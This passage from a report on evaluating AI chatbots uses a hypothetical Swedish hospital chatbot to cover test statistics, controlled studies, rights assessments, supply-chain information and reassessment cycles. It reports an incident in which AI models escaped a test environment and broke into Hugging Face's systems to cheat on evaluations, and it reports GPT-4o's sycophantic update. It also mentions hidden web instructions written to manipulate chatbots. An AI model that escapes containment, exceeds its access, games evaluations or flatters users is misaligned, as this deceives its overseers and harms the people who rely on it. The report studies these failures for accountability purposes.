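Small samples also hide real gaps. Suppose the pharmacists put 500 questions to the chatbot in each language and find 10 harmful replies in Swedish and 20 in Somali. The Somali rate is twice as high, but the 95% range for the difference runs from just below zero to about four percentage points, so chance could still explain it. Reporting only "no significant difference" would be a mistake because the gap may be real. Asking the same questions in both languages and comparing the replies pair by pair usually gives a more precise estimate, provided an interpreter has checked that each pair of questions means the same thing.

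### Reviewing the data

A data quality review examines the data behind a model, whereas the methods above examine its outputs. BSR divides the review into three parts. First, reviewers curate the data by removing harmful or irrelevant material and checking that what remains is accurate and represents the people who will use the system. Second, they record where each item came from and how it was processed, so that developers can trace a bad output to its source. Third, they document what the dataset contains, what it is suitable for and where it falls short.

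Test data needs review as much as training data does, and NOHARM shows how much work that review takes. Three physicians picked 149 promising cases from Stanford's records. Specialists then checked whether each case was realistic and whether its advice was right and complete. In 61% of cases, they made small changes to the advice or filled in missing details, even though the original advice came from specialists at a leading hospital. Wu and colleagues assigned reviewers from different institutions so that one hospital's habits wouldn't shape the answer key, and kept only cases that all the specialists approved.

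The Swedish hospital can do something similar on a small scale. If the software company trained the chatbot further on the hospital's leaflets, a nurse and a pharmacist could read every leaflet and remove the one with the old fasting rules. An interpreter could check whether the Somali leaflets cover the same topics as the Swedish ones. BSR suggests starting with the data problems that could hurt people most, which here would mean anything about drugs before surgery.

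However, data suppliers do most of this work, and a review by the hospital doesn't cover the developer's training text, which shaped most of the model's behaviour. Even if every leaflet is accurate, the model can combine two of them into a wrong answer. A review is more useful for explaining a failure found in testing than for showing that no failure will occur.

### Studies of what people do with a model's help

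In a controlled study, researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without a model and compare how well the groups perform. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differ much in other ways, so the researchers can attribute a clear difference in results to the model.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, while the others used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or their own knowledge.

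On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. When participants questioned the models, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included one. The control group, which had no model, did significantly better at naming relevant conditions and about equally well at deciding what to do next.

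The transcripts partly explain what went wrong. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Participants also struggled to pick the right suggestion from several. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

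Tests without human participants would not have revealed this. The models' scores on matching exam questions were largely unrelated to how participants did, and scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to human results below 20%. When language models played the patients, the results were better than with real people and only weakly related to them.

The three models in the study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are far behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date. With a better model, patients may get more of the right questions, but they will probably still leave things out. Professionals have had more success. In a randomised study that Wu and colleagues ran alongside NOHARM, 101 US physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources. They still left out many good suggestions from the model, and scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

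Developers also use controlled studies to test for dangerous abilities. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the steps of making a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Yet *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, so answering questions about a procedure is evidently a different skill from carrying it out in a laboratory.

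The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other, far too few to detect a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

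*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists typical failures, including too few participants, a control group that secretly uses AI, a model that its developer updates halfway through, and participants who know much more about AI than the eventual users. Hong and colleagues did fairly well at keeping their control group from using AI. They blocked language models on the group's laptops, and only four of its 76 members admitted to using AI occasionally.

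A hospital can't run an eight-week trial for every chatbot. It could instead ask 60 patients, half of them Somali speakers, to prepare for an imaginary operation, and give the chatbot to a random half of each language group. Sixty patients are too few to measure rare harms, but enough to reveal common problems, such as patients forgetting to mention that they take blood thinners.

### Towards a science of evaluation

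Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that these methods don't yet provide the kind of testing people expect for bridges or medicines. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. They draw three lessons from the history of other industries: tests should reflect real-world performance, testers should keep revising what they measure and how, and institutions that do this work need funding.

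They borrow from aviation the idea of simulating a product before anyone's life depends on it. They also borrow two practices from medicine, staged trials, which limit how many people an untested drug can hurt, and reporting systems for side effects that appear only after release. For example, reports to a US vaccine database helped reveal that some COVID-19 vaccines could cause inflammation of the heart muscle. The authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most at risk.

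Car safety illustrates the second lesson. Regulators first focused on bad drivers, then on protecting people inside the car, and later, in Europe, on protecting pedestrians and cyclists as well. A hospital might likewise start by counting false statements, learn from complaints that missing warnings do more harm, and change its marking rules.

The third lesson is that testing can be expensive. In 2022, running HELM, a broad set of language model tests, on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, even though two companies let the researchers use their models for free. No single hospital will pay for that, which is a good argument for shared test facilities and for outside testers who serve many hospitals.

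Staged trials seem the easiest of these ideas to transfer. The hospital could let nurses use the chatbot first, then 50 patients with a nurse reading every reply, and then everyone. Simulation is harder to transfer. Engineers can rely on a simulated wing because they understand how air flows over a real one, but Bean, Payne and colleagues found that simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones.

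Incident reporting has a different weakness, because harm caused by a chatbot's advice may never be traced to it. A patient who reacts badly to a vaccine usually knows about the injection, but Draelos and colleagues point out that after a disaster, hardly anyone is likely to search the patient's chat history for the cause. The hospital could avoid this problem by having a nurse ask every surgical patient on arrival what the chatbot told them and whether they followed its advice.

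## Combining test results with judgements about people

In the hospital's test, pharmacists found 2 harmful replies among 250 in Swedish and 10 among 250 in Somali. The pharmacists can't tell from these numbers whether Somali speakers act on the bad advice, or what the hospital owes them if they do. Human rights assessors would ask about both. Without the test, however, the assessors could have written only that Somali speakers might get worse answers, but not how much worse.

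### Three layers

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sort evaluations into three layers, depending on what the evaluator examines. Applied to the hospital, the layers look like this:

| Layer | What evaluators examine | Question for the hospital | Who is usually best placed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model, its data, its filters and its output | How often is the Somali advice wrong? | The model developer |
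| Human interaction | People using the system | Do patients notice a wrong answer, or ring the ward to check? | The product developer |
| Systemic impact | Institutions, the economy, society and the environment | Do hospitals employ fewer interpreters once they have chatbots? | Governments and independent groups |

The paper uses misinformation as an example. A capability test can show that a model often gets facts wrong. Whether anyone believes the false statements depends on who reads them and how clearly the product labels AI-written text, so evaluators have to study users. Whether the public loses trust in the news depends on other factors, such as whether a country has good fact-checkers.

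Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the approach from system safety, a branch of engineering. An older approach was to check each component separately and judge the whole system by the combined results. This works badly when people and software can interact in many ways, because harm can come from those interactions.

Results from different layers can conflict. A chatbot with a poor score may hurt nobody if a nurse reads every reply before the patient sees it. Conversely, in the British study described earlier, models did very well alone, but their users did not.

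The layers don't have to be completed in order, so the hospital can ask its interpreters about their hours before the pharmacists finish marking. The framework mainly organises evidence. If the medical advice is excellent and the interpreters are losing their jobs, the hospital's board still has to decide how much each finding matters.

### What developers can examine before anyone uses the model

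*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) divides social impacts into those evaluators can examine in a model without assuming a particular use and those they have to study in society. The first group has seven categories: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial costs, environmental costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. The second has five: trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and the wider environment.

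Each category on the model's side connects to at least one on society's side. For example, worse answers in Somali are a case of unequal performance and could add to inequality if Somali speakers come to depend on the chatbot.

The model's side is a slightly odd mix, because only some of it can be tested by prompting the model. Outsiders can test for stereotypes themselves, but they mostly depend on the developer to find out what data labellers earn and how much electricity training took.

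Solaiman and colleagues also warn that evaluations cannot justify a use that violates people's rights. A chatbot could give perfect medical advice in Somali and still violate its users' rights by passing every conversation to the migration authorities.

### What evaluators cover

The first large counts of safety evaluations cover the period up to late 2023. Of the evaluations that Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues had collected by October 2023, 75% tested text output, four tested audio and none tested video. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) extended the search to December and found more than 200 evaluations, most of which tested a model's output in isolation.

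Even popular topics had narrow coverage. Rauh and colleagues found 95 evaluations of toxic content and of how models portray groups, and 23% of these measured bias through links between occupations and two genders. Such a test can show that a model assumes nurses are women, but not whether a Somali speaker gets safe advice. Rauh and colleagues searched only English-language publications, so they may have missed work on other languages.

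Nobody seems to have repeated the count by layer for 2025 or 2026. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) describes a small but growing body of research on longer conversations. Most of these tests assumed a malicious user, so they leave out people with no harmful intent, such as a tired patient who asks five follow-up questions.

The best recent evidence is about who reports what. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. Using Solaiman and colleagues' seven categories, it scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) through 1 (a vague mention) and 2 (a concrete result with little context) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

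The comparison is probably biased towards outside studies. A developer's report scored zero on every topic it left out, but the researchers found outside studies by searching for work on each topic, so a paper about bias presumably lost no points for omitting carbon emissions. The only outside sources they included were peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. Still, outside studies scored higher in all seven categories, and the gap is too large to dismiss.

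Developers' reporting on the environment has clearly declined, from an average of at least 2 in the middle of 2022 to below 0.3 in each of the first three quarters of 2025. The researchers also report a decline for bias. Meta's reports fit this pattern, giving detailed results for its early models but only vague mentions for the latest one. But the average for bias rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest since early 2023. Only 11 models came out in that quarter, so the rise may not last.

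Ten interviews with developers help explain the gaps. One interviewee said companies run these evaluations if they help sell the product "or if regulation forces us". Another said companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Labour conditions appeared in only about 8% of developers' reports, and outsiders rarely covered them either.

These scores measure detail, so a badly designed test with a full description could get a 3. The study also left out Solaiman and colleagues' five societal categories. It therefore can't show whether coverage of people and society has improved since 2023.

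### How rights and tests inform each other

In a rights assessment, test results give the assessors a better estimate of how likely harm is, and they can reveal an affected group that nobody had thought of. For example, if replies get worse when patients misspell words, the assessors have a reason to talk to people with dyslexia.

Judgements about people can also guide what to test, which is at least as useful as the reverse. A tester with no list of rights would probably count only wrong answers. The right of access to information is a reason to count refusals too, separately for each language. *HealMed* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions in nine languages, includes such a count for open-ended questions. GPT-4o, an older model, never refused in English but refused 1.5% of the questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused none in those languages.

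Rights also help with setting the pass mark. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues stress that deciding what is "safe enough" is a value judgement that needs a legitimate process, such as an expert group or a deliberation centred on the people the system could affect. The pharmacists can establish that 1.1% of all replies are harmful, but they have no special authority to decide that Somali speakers should accept a rate of 4%.

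Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues point out that testing can itself put vulnerable people at risk. To find out whether patients without residence permits get worse answers, the hospital would have to record who has no permit. It would do better to ask a charity to write the questions such patients tend to ask, and have interpreters type them in.

### From a test score to a remedy

The harmful Somali replies show how the two kinds of evidence can be combined. The hospital first has to establish that the chatbot really performs worse in Somali. If the chatbot were equally good in both languages, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one in 25 tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the questions came from real patients, and Somali speakers may have asked harder ones.

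The paired test described earlier, which uses the same questions in both languages, would settle this if the translations are good. For *HealMed*, two medical experts checked every machine translation. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, using the corrected text changed accuracy on questions with fixed answers by an average of 3.8 to 5.8 percentage points, sometimes up and sometimes down. The hospital is trying to explain a 3.2-point gap. Accuracy and harm are different measures, but a careless translation could plausibly create or hide a gap of that size.

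Suppose the gap survives. The hospital still needs to know what patients do with a bad answer, so an interpreter and a nurse sit with patients who are using the chatbot. Swedish speakers often ring the ward to check. Somali speakers seldom do, because at night nobody there speaks Somali. With invented figures for how many patients act on bad advice, the calculation is:

| | Swedish | Somali |
|---|---|---|
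| Conversations a year | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful replies in the test | 0.8% | 4% |
| Expected harmful replies a year | 144 | 80 |
| Patients who act on one without checking | 1 in 10 | 1 in 3 |
| Patients who act on harmful advice each year | about 14 | about 27 |

Somali speakers have a tenth of the conversations but about two-thirds of the dangerous outcomes. Neither the test nor the observation alone would have shown this. The figures are rough, since the true Somali error rate could be from about 2% to 7%, and a few hours of observation give only a vague idea of who checks.

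The assessors can now name the rights at stake. Both groups face a risk to their health, and Somali speakers also have a non-discrimination claim because they bear far more of that risk. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) describes the more general concern that less accurate diagnoses in a patient's own language could widen existing health disparities.

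What the hospital should do depends on the cause. In *HealMed*, five leading commercial models lost between 1.9 and 5.5 percentage points of accuracy in languages with less digital text, while three models specialised in medicine lost between 13.6 and 20.8. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, found a similar pattern in Hausa, a West African language. Two fluent speakers independently scored 128 responses. A frontier model's score fell only from 2.00 in English to 1.75 in Hausa, with no harmful response in either. Gabriel and colleagues attribute the problem to the kind of small model that poorer health services can afford to run locally.

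Neither study included Somali, and 128 responses is a small sample. Even so, if the software company chose a small medical model because it sounded safer, switching to a stronger general model might remove much of the gap.

Until the hospital has arranged and tested a new model, it could restrict the Somali version to answers that an interpreter has approved in advance, and pass everything else to a nurse with an interpreter on the phone. A model could write the first drafts of these answers. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a small pilot at one centre, reviewers flagged only one case for further review, because of regional vocabulary. The interpreter's approval matters more for Somali, which is much harder for models than Spanish.

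None of this helps a patient who has already followed bad advice. In human rights practice, a remedy includes repairing the harm done to that person. The hospital should trace the patients who received the ten harmful replies, phone them in Somali, treat any injury and explain how to complain or claim compensation. It should then run a new test with different questions, because reusing the old ones would mainly show that somebody had fixed those particular answers.

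### Who knows what along the supply chain

The hospital found the fault but may never learn why the model performs worse in Somali, because the model developer holds the relevant information about training and testing.

*AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), a report for the US nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, draws on a workshop, meetings and interviews with more than 60 companies. Many struggled to get the information they needed from model developers and system vendors, especially about training data, its biases, and how the developer had measured risks.

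Some suppliers withhold this information for commercial reasons. Others are unable to provide it, because training datasets are too large for anyone to know well or because nobody can fully explain how the model reaches its answers. The supplier's contact may also be a salesperson or a lawyer who can't answer technical questions, and the supplier may never have received the information from the developer. The hospital could easily meet these last two problems when it asks the small software company about Somali.

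Berrick advises customers to ask fewer questions, find someone at the supplier who can answer them, and consider a different product if they don't get answers. One company found it useful to mention its legal obligations and the risk to the supplier's reputation. A bank can point to regulators who expect it to question its suppliers, but customers in other sectors may have less leverage.

Several companies said that suppliers had begun to share more information, partly through model and system cards, which describe a model and its test results. These cards might not help the hospital much. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* scored developers' reporting on unequal performance, using a scale on which 1 is a vague mention. Google averaged 1.33, OpenAI 1.18 and Anthropic 0.67.

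Berrick also notes that organisations may look less closely at well-known suppliers. This shortcut has some basis, since the big commercial models did well in *HealMed*, but a supplier's good reputation can't replace testing its model in Somali.

Berrick refers to "many" and "some" companies without giving numbers, and the companies spoke anonymously in 2024, so the report is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), lists related problems with existing protections, including difficulty identifying what caused a harm and a lack of effective remedies. In the accompanying announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair called for protections covering the entire supply chain.

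The hospital can test the chatbot's output without knowing anything about the training data, and it can send the failed replies up the chain with the patients' details removed. It needs the developer's knowledge mainly to find the cause of the failures and to judge whether a repair will also work for untested questions.

### Do technical methods crowd out rights?

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that the public discussion treats risk as an objective property of models, although people choose which risks to name and measure. Technical vocabulary makes these choices look neutral. When risk is seen as a property of the model, managing it falls to AI companies and technical experts, and questions about rights, accountability and remedy get pushed aside.

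One of their examples is an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get data for cheating on evaluations. Early accounts focused on the runaway AI. An independent investigation excluded governance from its scope, even though it described several human design decisions that had contributed to the incident.

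The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* similarly warns that risk management is drifting towards practices that suit large technology companies and their mostly technical experts but don't reduce harm enough. The coverage surveys give this view some support, since most of the evaluations they found examined only the model. Domino and Weedon's own evidence is weaker, because they picked two prominent incidents, and how people discussed those doesn't show how companies assess ordinary products.

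The opposing worry is that nobody can check a qualitative assessment. A sceptical reader can't show that a "medium" should be a "high", and the hospital can't tell whether a new model has reduced the risk. Berrick's companies often couldn't determine whether they had reduced a risk to an acceptable level, partly because some risks are subjective and have no standard measure.

But they also had trouble with tests. Berrick's example is a chatbot that produces far fewer stereotypes in testing, a result that may not hold once real people use it.

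The objection is much stronger against bare ratings than against specific statements about people. "Somali speakers don't ring the ward at night because nobody there speaks Somali" contains no number, but anyone can check part of it by ringing the ward. The hospital could require a statement like this behind every rating, along with a note of who said it and what evidence would change the assessor's mind. Domino and Weedon's argument is a reason to let patients help decide what the pharmacists count, not to count less, since the case for a remedy in Somali started with 250 marked replies.

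## When an assessment goes out of date, and how it is repeated

The 500 replies the pharmacists marked show how the chatbot performed when they tested it. The failure rate of 1.1% may no longer hold if the software company installs a different model or a second clinic starts using the chatbot, and rereading the assessment would not show whether it does. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for public bodies, warns that AI systems have no "final version" to validate against.

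### Why assessments age

According to the toolkit, an assessment can go out of date because of changes in data, model updates, shifts in how people use the system, or outside events. BSR adds small impacts that build up over time. Each cause needs separate attention because it makes a different part of the assessment unreliable.

| What changes | Hospital example | What becomes unreliable | Who might notice first |
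|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The software company switches to another model | The test results | The software company |
| Tools and features | The chatbot can now cancel appointments | The list of possible harms | The hospital's IT department |
| Users and places | A maternity clinic puts the chatbot on its own website | The account of who is at risk | Midwives |
| The political setting | A new law lets the migration authorities request patients' messages | The severity of a privacy breach | Lawyers and charities |
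| The number of small impacts | Somali speakers get slightly worse advice for three years | Severity ratings based on single incidents | Possibly nobody |

Model updates get the most attention, and the hospital has some control over them. Developers often sell access to versions of a model labelled by date, which stay the same until the developer retires them. This gives the software company some choice about when to switch.

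A new tool can make an unchanged model more dangerous. If the chatbot can only talk about appointments, a misunderstanding means the patient has to make a phone call, but once it can cancel them, the same misunderstanding can lose the patient a place in the queue for surgery. Sometimes the new tool belongs to somebody else. In an example from BSR, a user asks a chatbot for several pieces of code, each harmless by itself, and assembles them into a malicious program on another platform. The chatbot's filter no longer prevents the harm, although it works exactly as it did in testing.

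How people use a system can also change without anyone planning it. If a local helpline closes, patients may start asking the hospital's chatbot about antidepressants at night, a use nobody considered when the main topic was fasting.

Changes in the political setting are easy to miss because no technical test can detect them. Under the hypothetical law in the table, a leaked message that would once have embarrassed a patient could get them deported, while the chatbot's test scores stay the same. BSR recommends reassessing ahead of major political shifts and taking extra care during armed conflicts and contentious elections.

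Accumulation is the hardest to catch because nothing happens on any particular day. TikTok's video feed illustrates the problem, though it isn't a chatbot. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok had not adequately assessed the "rabbit hole effect" of its feed. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains the concern that the feed keeps recommending similar videos, for example about sadness or body image, to people who have already watched some. A reviewer who judged the videos one at a time could pass them all. The same could happen at the hospital if an anxious patient asks about chest pain twenty times in a month and gets an acceptable, soothing reply each time. A pharmacist who marks single replies would never see the pattern. Someone would have to read one patient's conversations in order,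 which needs its own privacy safeguard.

### How quickly models change

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators give a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and have timed skilled people on most of them. They fit a curve to the model's successes and failures to find the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

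Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow roughly tenfold in a year (12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.33 doublings, and 2^3.33 ≈ 10).

METR measures each model separately, and this trend line runs through the results of successively newer models. If the hospital keeps the same model for a year, its chatbot doesn't improve. The tenfold figure is relevant if the hospital replaces a leading model with its successor a year later. It is also relevant to an unchanged chatbot, because someone who hides instructions on a web page to manipulate it can use the latest model to write them. Last year's security test may therefore be too optimistic.

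The estimated growth rate is fairly reliable, but the time horizon measured for any particular model is less so. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in the doubling time would put yearly growth between about 8 and 13 times.

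A tenfold increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR also expects horizons to differ greatly between fields. The trend gives the hospital a reason to distrust any year-old statement about what language models can't do, but not a way to estimate how many replies about blood thinners are wrong.

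### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

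The problem arose in training, where OpenAI scores a model's replies with several "reward signals" and the model learns to produce replies that score well. The update combined several changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the ratings probably increased the flattery.

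OpenAI did check the update before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, and the results generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide | The users whom the model flattered weren't malicious |
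| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some said that it felt slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but none of this work was part of the release checks. The company then relied on good quantitative results despite the unease of a few testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

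After the release, OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night, staff tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI found a problem through monitoring in a weekend that its earlier checks had missed. But it had hundreds of millions of users to learn from and an older version it could restore. The hospital has about 385 conversations a week, so a subtle change of tone could go unnoticed for months.

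OpenAI promised several changes, and two of them matter for anyone who reassesses a model. Behavioural faults, including deception and problems with personality, can now block a release even if the only evidence is the testers' judgement. Customers also need to know about an update before they can reassess the model, and OpenAI hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected hardly anyone to notice the difference. It has since concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates.

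The case also shows two causes of ageing acting together. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A flattering reply could do great harm to someone who wants to stop taking their medication, far more than it would to someone asking about a spreadsheet formula. The account is candid, but it is the company's own and includes no estimate of how many people acted on such replies.

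### Grok's image editing and Article 34

The dispute over Grok is about whether the company assessed a new feature at all. Grok is a chatbot that its owner built into the social media platform X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users could have it alter photos of real people, and many used it to undress women and children in the images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that users made and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images this way.

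Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and assess the systemic risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal content, and Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. Platforms must repeat the assessment at least once a year, which covers gradual changes, and also before they introduce any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

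The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January 2026. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, and whether X carried out a special assessment of them and sent it to the Commission before deployment. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* says X will have to submit the special assessment, but a report written after the images had spread could not have prevented them.

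Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found no mention of Grok as a risk. From the legal and technical links between Grok and X, Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a "related system", which Article 34 also covers, though X might argue that a chatbot is a separate service. Platforms could avoid the duty to assess risks if they could decide for themselves which built-in services to leave out. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that out.

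Her reading of the reports doesn't settle the case, because X could have sent the Commission a separate, unpublished assessment. Whether it did is part of the investigation. But the reports suggest that such an assessment might have been weak. X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate, and its sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with checking users' ages and limiting children's access. Those measures don't protect a child who has never used X and whose photo an adult uploads. Image editing had changed who was at risk, so an assessor who only updated last year's answers could easily have missed these children.

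On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the investigation began, Vergnolle still treated its outcome as undecided. The Commission has set no public deadline, according to *Commission expands DSA investigation into X to cover Grok integration* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. If the Commission finds an infringement, it can demand changes and impose a fine.

The Commission has already fined X €120 million, but in a separate case, so the fine is not evidence that X broke its duty to assess Grok. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the fine was partly for the platform's misleading blue checkmarks, and that X, with the support of the US Justice Department, is asking the EU's General Court to annul it.

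### A working cycle

Principle 17 of the UN Guiding Principles says that a company's human rights checks should be ongoing, because risks change along with its activities and surroundings. The official commentary on Principle 18, which covers how to identify and assess impacts, recommends doing this before a new activity, before major decisions such as a product launch, when the surroundings change, and periodically in between.

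For the repeat assessments, the hospital can use the light checks that BSR recommends for routine work, which pass only the risky cases on to specialists. BSR calls this "gating and escalation", and bases the checks' questions on what an earlier in-depth study found to be risky. OECD guidance recommends a similar gradual approach. The hospital could combine this approach with the UK toolkit's advice on monitoring in the following cycle.

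Suppose that the software company proposes to replace the chatbot's small medical model with a stronger general one, to reduce the errors in Somali.

1. **Baseline study.** The hospital did its in-depth assessment before the launch. For later comparisons, it needs to have kept the model's version number, the list of tools, the test questions, the marked replies and the reasons for each rating. Without these records, staff can say that the chatbot has changed but not whether it has got worse.

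2. **Triggers.** The contract obliges the software company to announce every change to the model, the standing instructions or the tools at least four weeks ahead. (For developers of general-purpose models, the EU's Code of Practice has its own rules on updates.) New users, a change in the law and a serious complaint are also triggers. The proposed switch clearly counts.

3. **Quick screening.** Someone in the IT department answers five questions. Could the change affect advice about medicines or operations? Can the chatbot do anything new? Will new groups of people use it? Could patients' messages reach anyone new? Has anything gone wrong that might be connected? A "yes" or a "don't know" sends the change to a pharmacist and a nurse. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, this treats ignorance as a warning.

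4. **Escalation.** The switch gets a "yes" on the first question and, because a different developer would process the messages, another on the fourth. The pharmacist and the nurse reopen the parts of the assessment on medical advice and privacy. They don't need to repeat the interviews about who rings the ward at night, since a new model doesn't give the ward any Somali-speaking staff.

5. **Repeat tests.** The pharmacists put both the old questions and a fresh set to the new model. An interpreter and a nurse also chat with it freely for an afternoon and write down whatever feels wrong, as OpenAI's testers did.

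6. **Decision.** A committee with the power to refuse the change reads the results. It also makes sure that the software company can restore the old model within a day.

7. **Monitoring.** Staff keep reading conversations after the switch, most closely in the first weeks.

8. **Incident reports.** Complaints, injuries and near misses go into one log, and anything serious sends the chatbot back to the third step. The UK Government encourages its departments to share their logs of AI risks centrally. Swedish hospitals that use the same model would benefit from doing likewise, because one hospital's accident could be another's warning.

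In the fifth step, the new model may give fewer harmful replies than the old one and still make new errors. Suppose the old model gave 10 harmful replies to the 250 Somali questions and the new one gives 6, having corrected eight of the ten errors, repeated two, and made four on questions that the old model answered safely. The models differ on twelve questions, and the new one does better on eight of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 39% of the time, so the hospital can't yet conclude that the new model is safer. If two of the four new errors concern blood thinners, the committee should refuse the switch until the software company has dealt with them, even though the total has fallen.

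Monitoring also depends on which conversations people read. About 1% of conversations, or roughly four a week, concern blood thinners. A nurse who reads 50 conversations at random each week will see one of these about every two weeks. It would be better to read all four, plus a smaller random sample to catch problems that nobody expected.

Small impacts that accumulate won't set off any of the triggers, so the assessment also needs to be repeated on a fixed schedule. Once a year, the hospital could count the year's harmful replies in each language, check whether the interpreters' hours have fallen, and ask the charity that works with undocumented patients whether they still trust the chatbot.

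### Is one thorough assessment enough?

An eight-step cycle is a lot of work for a hospital that wanted help with questions about fasting. There is a reasonable case for doing one good assessment before launch and not repeating it.

The hospital can turn the chatbot down most easily at that point, because a year later patients will be relying on it and some of the interpreters may have left. A single assessment also makes responsibility clear, because one named person signs it. When a dozen people each review a small change, they can all approve their own parts without anyone assessing the chatbot as a whole.

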